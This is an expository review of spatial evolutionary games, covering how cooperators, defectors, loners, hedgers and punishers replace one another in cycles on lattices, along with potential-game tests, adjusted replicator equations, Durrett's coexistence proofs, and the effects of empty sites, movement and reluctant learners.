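A defector earns more than the cooperator it meets. This difference is added to how much more a cooperator earns than the safe player it meets and how much more a safe player earns than the defector it meets. A difference is negative if the first player named earns less.

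| Game | Defector over cooperator | Cooperator over safe player | Safe player over defector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with loners | *b* | 0 | 0 | *b* |
| Snowdrift game with loners | 2*r* | 0 | 0 | 2*r* |
| Prisoner's dilemma with exiters | *b* | −*e* | *e* | *b* |
| Either game with an individual solution | 2*c* | *c*<sub>I</sub> − 2*c* | *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub> | *b* |

Szabó and Hódsági (2016), in *The role of mixed strategies in spatial evolutionary games*, use this sum to identify potential games, for which it is zero. In a potential game, a single quantity, the potential, rises whenever one player switches to a strategy with a higher payoff while the others keep theirs. Players who switch only to raise their own payoff can therefore never return to where they started. If the sum is not zero, no potential exists, and some sequence of switches ends where it began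 even though the players who switched gained overall.

A third strategy that mixes cooperation and defection creates no cycle. Suppose a driver at the snowdrift shovels half the time. With the payoffs used earlier, a defector earns 2 more than the cooperator it meets. On average, a cooperator earns 1 less than the mixer it meets, and a mixer earns 1 less than the defector it meets, so the three differences sum to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Szabó and Hódsági show that this sum is zero for every mixing probability.

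The effect of a zero sum depends on how players change strategy. Under the logit rule, a player compares what each strategy would earn against its current neighbours and usually picks the one that would earn the most. At low noise, the arrangement with the highest potential prevails. Szabó and Hódsági calculated that this arrangement never includes mixers, and their simulations agreed. In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors alternate in a chessboard pattern.

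Copying removes this guarantee, because a player who copies a successful neighbour may end up earning less. For example, when a cooperator copies the defector exploiting it, each then faces a defector. Under the Fermi rule with *K* = 0.3, mixers who cooperated half the time took over the lattice for some snowdrift payoffs. At the border with the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone cooperator earns nothing, Szabó and Hódsági also found states with all three strategies. A zero sum therefore doesn't rule out coexistence when players copy one another.

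A non-zero sum doesn't guarantee coexistence either. In the snowdrift game with an individual solution at *b* = 2.1, the sum is 2.1 at costs of 1.52, 1.64 and 1.76, yet coexistence disappears at 1.64. The cost cancels out of the sum, as do the payoffs of loners and exiters. The sum also omits the payoff from mutual cooperation, which lets cooperators spread among safe players.

### Adjusting the payoffs for a network

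Under weak selection, β is close to zero and payoffs affect copying only slightly. Players therefore copy one another almost at random, which produces a predictable amount of clustering. On a large network where everyone has *k* neighbours, a player with a rare strategy shares it, on average, with a fraction 1/(*k* − 1) of their neighbours.

Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, use this clustering to derive an equation for the Fermi rule. For two-player games it reduces to the ordinary replicator equation with adjusted payoffs. If *a*<sub>ij</sub> is what strategy *i* earns against strategy *j*, the adjusted payoff is

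*a*<sub>ij</sub> + (*a*<sub>ii</sub> + *a*<sub>ij</sub> − *a*<sub>ji</sub> − *a*<sub>jj</sub>)/(*k* − 2).

The added term represents local competition. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, a strategy on a network benefits when it earns a lot against both itself and its rival, and when its rival earns little against both strategies.

In the snowdrift game with an individual solution and four neighbours, a few cooperators among players with individual solutions have an adjusted payoff of *b* + *c*<sub>I</sub> − 3.5*c*, while the players around them earn *b* − *c*<sub>I</sub>. The cooperators therefore spread if *c*<sub>I</sub> is above 1.75*c*. A few cooperators among defectors have an adjusted payoff of 1.5*b* − 3.5*c*, while the defectors earn nothing, so the cooperators spread if *b* is above 7*c*/3.

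Counting neighbours gave the same two values, a cost of 1.75*c* at which paired cooperators overtake individual solutions and a benefit of 7*c*/3 at which the gap between the two regions of coexistence closes. The values match because a rare cooperator beside a player with another strategy has three other neighbours, each of whom cooperates with a probability of one third. It therefore has one cooperating neighbour on average, like a cooperator in a pair, and only averages matter under weak selection.

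The thresholds depend on the rule for changing strategy. Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the site. For this rule, the formula in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives thresholds of about 1.69*c* and 1.8*c*. Cooperators could then spread among defectors even in part of the prisoner's dilemma, where *b* is below 2*c*.

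The adjusted payoffs explain only one of the two routes to coexistence. At *b* = 2.1, defectors replace cooperators and individual solutions replace defectors, so the cycle closes once cooperators can replace individual solutions. This happens at a cost of 1.75, just below the 1.76 at which Takesue saw cyclic dominance. At a cost of 1.52, the theory predicts that a few scattered cooperators will fail to spread, but all three strategies coexist on the lattice.

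### Will the cycle settle?

Even a complete cycle can end in extinction if the swings in the strategies' shares keep growing. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, gives the test for the replicator equation. The first step is to subtract a constant from each column of the payoff table so that every strategy earns zero against itself. Each strategy then gains against the one it replaces and loses against the one that replaces it. The shares settle at a mixture if the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses.

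Applying this test to the adjusted payoffs of the five games gives the following results for four neighbours. This calculation is not in the published studies.

| Game | The strategies form a cycle if | The shares then settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with loners | Always | Always |
| Snowdrift game with loners | *r* > 0.75 | Always |
| Prisoner's dilemma with exiters | *e* < 0.25 | Never |
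| Snowdrift game with an individual solution | *c*<sub>I</sub> > 1.75*c* and *b* < 7*c*/3 | If *c*<sub>I</sub> > *bc*/(*b* − *c*) |
| Prisoner's dilemma with an individual solution | *c*<sub>I</sub> > 1.75*c* | Never |

Under weak selection, the cycle always settles with loners but never with exiters, which is further evidence that the partner's payoff matters.

However, on the square lattice at β = 10, exiters coexist with cooperators and defectors even at exit payoffs above 0.25. Selection there is far from weak, and the equation uses a single set of strategy shares for the whole population, so it cannot represent distant regions whose shares rise and fall at different times. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018) calls the equation a very good approximation for infinitely large networks with negligible clustering, but the equation is derived from pair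 approximation, which ignores the square lattice's short loops.

Three strategies can also coexist without a full cycle. In the snowdrift game with loners, the adjusted payoffs give a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors when *r* is between 0.25 and 0.75, and loners can enter if they earn more than the mixture does. At *Q* = 0.5, loners can enter only if *r* is above about 0.58. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, loners died out at *r* = 0.55 and survived at *r* = 0.65, which fits the prediction even though the simulations used low noise.

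### A proof for some lattices

The adjusted equation relies on an approximation, but Durrett proved that a similar one becomes exact on infinite lattices of three or more dimensions as selection becomes very weak. Over large distances and long periods, each strategy's local share diffuses while also following a replicator equation with adjusted payoffs, and the size of the adjustment depends on the lattice.

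To prove coexistence, Durrett looks for a quantity that becomes infinite when any strategy's share reaches zero and always falls when a share gets close to zero. If such a quantity, called a repelling function, exists, the equation pushes rare strategies back up, and all three strategies survive on the lattice when selection is weak enough. Durrett constructs repelling functions for several kinds of game in which at least one pair of strategies forms a stable mixture and the missing strategy can invade every such mixture. The adjusted snowdrift game with loners has this structure at *Q* = 0.5 when *r* is between 0.58 and 0.75.

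One of Durrett's examples is a model of bone cancer with cells that break down bone, cells that build it and tumour cells. The cells that break down bone form a stable mixture with each of the other two types. Tumour cells can invade the mixture of healthy cells only if they gain more from the cells that break down bone than bone-building cells do. Bone-building cells can invade the mixture containing tumour cells only if they gain more than tumour cells do. In a well-mixed population, these requirements contradict each other, so the three types cannot coexist in this way. On the lattice, the adjustment gives tumour cells an extra advantage over bone-building cells, and both requirements can hold at once.

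The proof doesn't cover the square lattice. Durrett's method starts from a state in which several strategies persist under random copying alone. This is possible in three or more dimensions, but in two dimensions random copying eventually makes every neighbourhood uniform. Durrett also has no general result for rock-paper-scissors games, and the method fails when two strategies can each resist the other, as cooperators and individual solutions do at costs between 1.25*c* and 1.75*c*.

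Durrett's result is complete for such a pair without a third strategy, and the same rule that Ohtsuki and Kato found for a row of groups determines the winner. Cooperators therefore beat individual solutions if the cost is above 1.5*c*, which is consistent with clusters regrowing at 1.52.

### Empty sites and movement

Simulations can show how fragile coexistence is when selection is strong. In *Risk and interaction aversion*, Canova and Arenzon (2018) simulated the prisoner's dilemma with loners on a square lattice, leaving randomly chosen sites permanently empty. They kept the loner's payoff at 0.3 and *K* at 0.1, and used lattices with up to about four million sites. They updated all players at the same time, which lowered the temptation at which loners begin to survive on a full lattice from about 1.026 to 1.013.

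Leaving up to about 30 per cent of the sites empty had little effect. With 35 per cent empty, loners died out at temptations up to about 1.5, even though defectors, which they can replace, were usually abundant. Cooperators then did no better than if loners had never been present. Canova and Arenzon suggest that the occupied sites form a network too thin and irregular to support loners. At this density, cooperators could die out and then reappear at a higher temptation, where loners survived and the cycle resumed.

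Once more than about 41 per cent of the sites are empty, no connected group of players spans the lattice. The population breaks into small clusters that soon stop changing. All three strategies can still be present, but only because different ones have won in different clusters, not because they keep replacing one another.

Movement reversed much of this damage. In Canova and Arenzon's model, each player picked a random neighbouring site after the copying step and, if it was empty, moved there with a fixed probability. At a temptation of 1.4, even a little movement restored the cycle at densities where loners had died out or the clusters had frozen. More movement generally meant more loners and fewer cooperators and defectors. But when only about 15 per cent of the sites were occupied, strategies easily died out by chance.

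Movement can also destroy coexistence by mixing the population too thoroughly. Szolnoki and colleagues describe two experiments with three strains of *E. coli* that replace one another in a cycle. In the laboratory, all three strains survived only if the bacteria kept their positions on a dish. In mice that shared a cage, each mouse's intestine was more like a well-mixed population, but migration between mice was enough to keep all three strains alive.

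### Reluctant learners and the survival of the weakest

When strategies replace one another in a cycle, protecting one can help the strategy that replaces it. Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, studied the prisoner's dilemma with loners at a temptation of 1.1 on an 800 × 800 lattice. They made players of one strategy less likely to change by multiplying all their copying probabilities by a number below 1.

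| Reluctant players | Strategy that gains most |
|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defectors |
| Defectors | Loners |
| Loners | Cooperators |

When cooperators were reluctant, the shares of both cooperators and loners fell. If defectors replace cooperators more slowly, the model with fixed replacement rates predicts fewer loners but more cooperators and defectors, so this change explains only the fall in loners. Reluctant cooperators also copy loners less often, so on balance they should replace loners faster. This would further increase the share of defectors and could explain why the share of cooperators fell.

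The three-strategy pattern lasts only while cooperators, defectors and loners keep replacing one another in a cycle. With a loner's payoff of 0.85 and very reluctant cooperators, loners died out and cooperators coexisted with defectors, which is normally impossible at a temptation to defect of 1.1.

Szolnoki and colleagues report a related effect, the "law of the weakest," in finite, well-mixed populations with fixed replacement rates. When a cycle breaks down in these populations, the strategy that replaces its victim most slowly is the most likely to be the last survivor.

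Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a spatial version of this in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*. In their game, a cooperator gives any partner a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to itself, and a defector gives nothing. A third type, based on the tit-for-tat strategy, recognises its partner's strategy. It gives defectors nothing, cooperators 1.5 times the normal donation at 1.5 times the cost, and its own kind a different amount. Without this third type, defectors take over the lattice.

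When tit-for-tat players gave one another the normal donation, all three strategies coexisted. Defectors replaced cooperators, cooperators replaced tit-for-tat players, and tit-for-tat players replaced defectors. When tit-for-tat players gave one another only a tenth of that donation, they became much weaker against both other strategies, yet they took over the whole lattice.

Tit-for-tat players took over in two stages. First, cooperators quickly replaced the tit-for-tat players they met, which broke the cycle, and defectors then replaced the cooperators. A few tit-for-tat clusters survived because they had no cooperators nearby and grew so slowly that they rarely met the remaining cooperators before those died out. These clusters then gradually replaced the defectors. This takeover did not occur in a well-mixed population, where tit-for-tat players cannot be isolated from cooperators.

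The sum of pairwise advantages is 1.65 in both cases, so it doesn't predict the change from coexistence to takeover. The winners earn only 0.09 per meeting, while two ordinary cooperators would earn 0.9.

Mutation would probably reverse this outcome, as it does with full cooperation in the exit game. A single cooperator among the winners would earn 1.4 per meeting, while each of its neighbours would earn only about 0.28 on average.

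### Hedgers as a fourth strategy

A fourth strategy can take the safe option's place in the cycle without being safe. Guo, Song and colleagues added hedgers to the prisoner's dilemma with loners in *A novel route to cyclic dominance in voluntary social dilemmas* (2020). A hedger pays a cost α to learn what its partner will do, then cooperates with cooperators and other hedgers but defects against defectors. It earns 1 − α when both cooperate and −α against a defector. Cooperators can replace hedgers because they get the same benefits from cooperation without paying α.

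A lone hedger among defectors always does worse than the defectors. Two adjacent hedgers surrounded by defectors each earn 1 − 4α, which is more than any defector around them earns if α is below 0.25. Like cooperators among exiters, hedgers need neighbors of their own type, and the number they need depends on the payoffs.

Guo and colleagues simulated the game with a loner's payoff of 0.3 and *K* = 0.1, on lattices of up to 1,500 × 1,500:

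| Hedging cost α | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Hedgers replace loners in the cycle at every temptation |
| 0.22 | Loners complete the cycle at lower temptations, hedgers at higher ones |
| 0.40 | Hedgers die out and loners complete the cycle |

All four strategies coexisted only in a narrow range of intermediate costs. Guo and colleagues measured how often players switched between each pair of strategies and found that, within this range, hedgers and loners both replaced defectors, while hedgers slowly replaced loners. Loners survived because they gained more from defectors than they lost to hedgers.

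In another simulation, at a temptation of 2, Guo and colleagues placed three clusters of cooperators among defectors. One was giant and directly exposed to the defectors, while the two smaller ones were surrounded by thin layers, one of hedgers and the other of loners. The defectors quickly wore down the giant cluster, but each smaller cluster turned into a mixture of three strategies that spread outwards. At that temptation, a cluster's size mattered less than having a third strategy beside it that could replace defectors.

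### When non-participants affect the group

Cycles in larger groups can also break down when non-participants change what everyone else receives. In the well-mixed public goods game with punishers that Song and colleagues studied, the cycle of cooperators, defectors and non-participants gives punishers a chance to become established. If non-participants receive a payoff of 1 and have no effect on others, punishers dominate once the multiplier on contributions reaches about 2. This threshold falls to about 1.4 if each non-participant adds 1 to the shared pool, and rises to about 3 if each removes 1.

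The added benefit helps punishers only if the payoff for opting out is high enough. When each non-participant adds 1 to the pool, punishers dominate only if this payoff is above about 0.6. At 0.5, defectors take over. If half of a group opts out, each defector receives 1 from the non-participants' contributions alone, twice what it would get by opting out.

Harm to the pool was less disruptive at the same payoff. When each non-participant removed 1 from the pool, the chance that a single contributor would eventually take over a population of non-participants fell from 16 to 5 per cent. The cycle slowed but continued, and punishers still prevailed.
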